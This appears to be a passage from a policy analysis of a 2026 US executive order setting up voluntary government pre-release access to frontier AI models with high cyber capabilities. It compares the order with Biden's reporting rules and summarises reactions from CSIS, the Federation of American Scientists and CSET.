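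### The order prompted by Mythos

That podcast episode was mainly about a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic had said in April that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and federal agencies hurried to get access to it.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, describes a few weeks when the White House seemed ready to go further than Biden had. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration also appeared to consider making companies share their models before general release. Technology companies and other White House officials pushed back against both ideas.

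The draft proposed only voluntary sharing. Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May in front of leading technology executives but called off the ceremony. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, that Trump was concerned the policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed a revised version on 2 June. Mehta and Williams found it largely similar to a leaked draft, except that it cut the period of early government access from 90 days to 30.

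White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Order 14409, deals with frontier models in section 3. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with these parts:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
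3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Some accounts, including the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), say the access comes thirty days before public release. The order itself sets it at thirty days before release to "other trusted partners". For a model like Mythos, which went to a restricted group first, that release could come months before the public one.

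The order resembles section 4.2 in its concern with dangerous capabilities, but differs from it in almost every practical respect.

| | Biden's order, section 4.2 | Trump's Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above 10^26 operations, under the interim rule | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
| What the government receives | Information on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
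| When | From the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons, software flaws, influence on events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Duty on the developer | Compulsory | None |

Officials could learn more from a participating company under the new arrangement than from a written report, because they can run their own tests. The arrangement also defines covered models by what they can do, which avoids the weakness CSET staff saw in the compute threshold. But the government learns nothing from companies that don't take part, and the framework does not call for information about biological risks, self-replication or training plans.

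Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, but a reporting requirement is none of these. The survey power in the Defense Production Act was also still available, so an analyst who wanted the 2023 requirement back could have argued for adding it to Trump's order without asking him to reverse the order.

Mythos might have been the example. If training it took more than 10^26 operations, as an outside estimate suggests, the repealed requirement would have made Anthropic report the results of any tests of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Officials might then have had more time to prepare. It is hard to know how much difference this would have made, because Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI and may have told the government voluntarily.

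### How the centers responded to the order

Mehta, who had taken over the podcast when Allen left CSIS, first discussed the order while it was on hold, in CSIS's *Pope Leo Weighs in on AI and Trump Postpones Mythos-Inspired Executive Order* (28 May 2026). According to its description, the episode covered what the order probably contained and why Trump had cancelled the signing. The commentary Mehta wrote with Williams after 2 June is much better evidence of his views.

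Mehta and Williams called the order "a tentative step in the right direction" but doubted that it would change how companies deal with the government. Its provisions on sharing models were "purely voluntary", and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before public release. On this view, the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies.

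They also questioned who would run it. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, while the offices with most of the government's cyber expertise only advise. They thought the White House chief of staff's role in designating covered models suggested that politics might outweigh technical knowledge. The order gives some reason for concern, since it requires officials to consult the chief of staff, among others. But it assigns the designation to the director of the NSA, a technical agency.

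The two then argued for regulation, citing polls in which Americans were skeptical of AI's benefits and overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate it, even if innovation suffered somewhat. They added that AI companies' enormous valuations depend on mass adoption, so public distrust could undermine the American dominance that Trump wanted. They concluded that the administration would "be wise" to listen to more of the public and "consider regulatory steps" that balance leadership with innovation.

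This comes closer than any other CSIS publication since the repeal to asking for binding rules on AI developers. It also departs from Allen's emphasis on voluntary testing, which is interesting because Mehta had worked at both Google and OpenAI. However, he and Williams named no particular rule and did not mention the 2023 reporting requirement. A consumer-protection law or a rule on data centers might satisfy their argument as well as a duty to report test results would. They also argue mainly from public trust, whereas the case for telling the government about dangerous models does not depend on whether AI is popular.

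The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organization, proposed more specific fixes. A proposal in its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects to letting the same officials set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch their mistakes. It also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and it recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors. FAS was still pressing for changes in October, when it last updated *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). These proposals would make voluntary testing more credible without making it mandatory.

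As of December 2026, CSET has no known commentary on Order 14409. Its AGORA database has an entry titled *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, with a machine-generated summary and a label marking the document as especially important or interesting. The entry hardly counts as an opinion, but CSET staff may have commented elsewhere, since they often talk to journalists about testing.

One part of the order does match a CSET recommendation. CSET's March 2025 submission urged the administration to draw on the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks when evaluating AI, and Trump gave the NSA the central role in deciding which models to cover. CSET was probably one of many organizations suggesting this, and Mythos made the NSA an obvious choice. The order contains nothing like the reporting procedures CSET proposed in the same submission.
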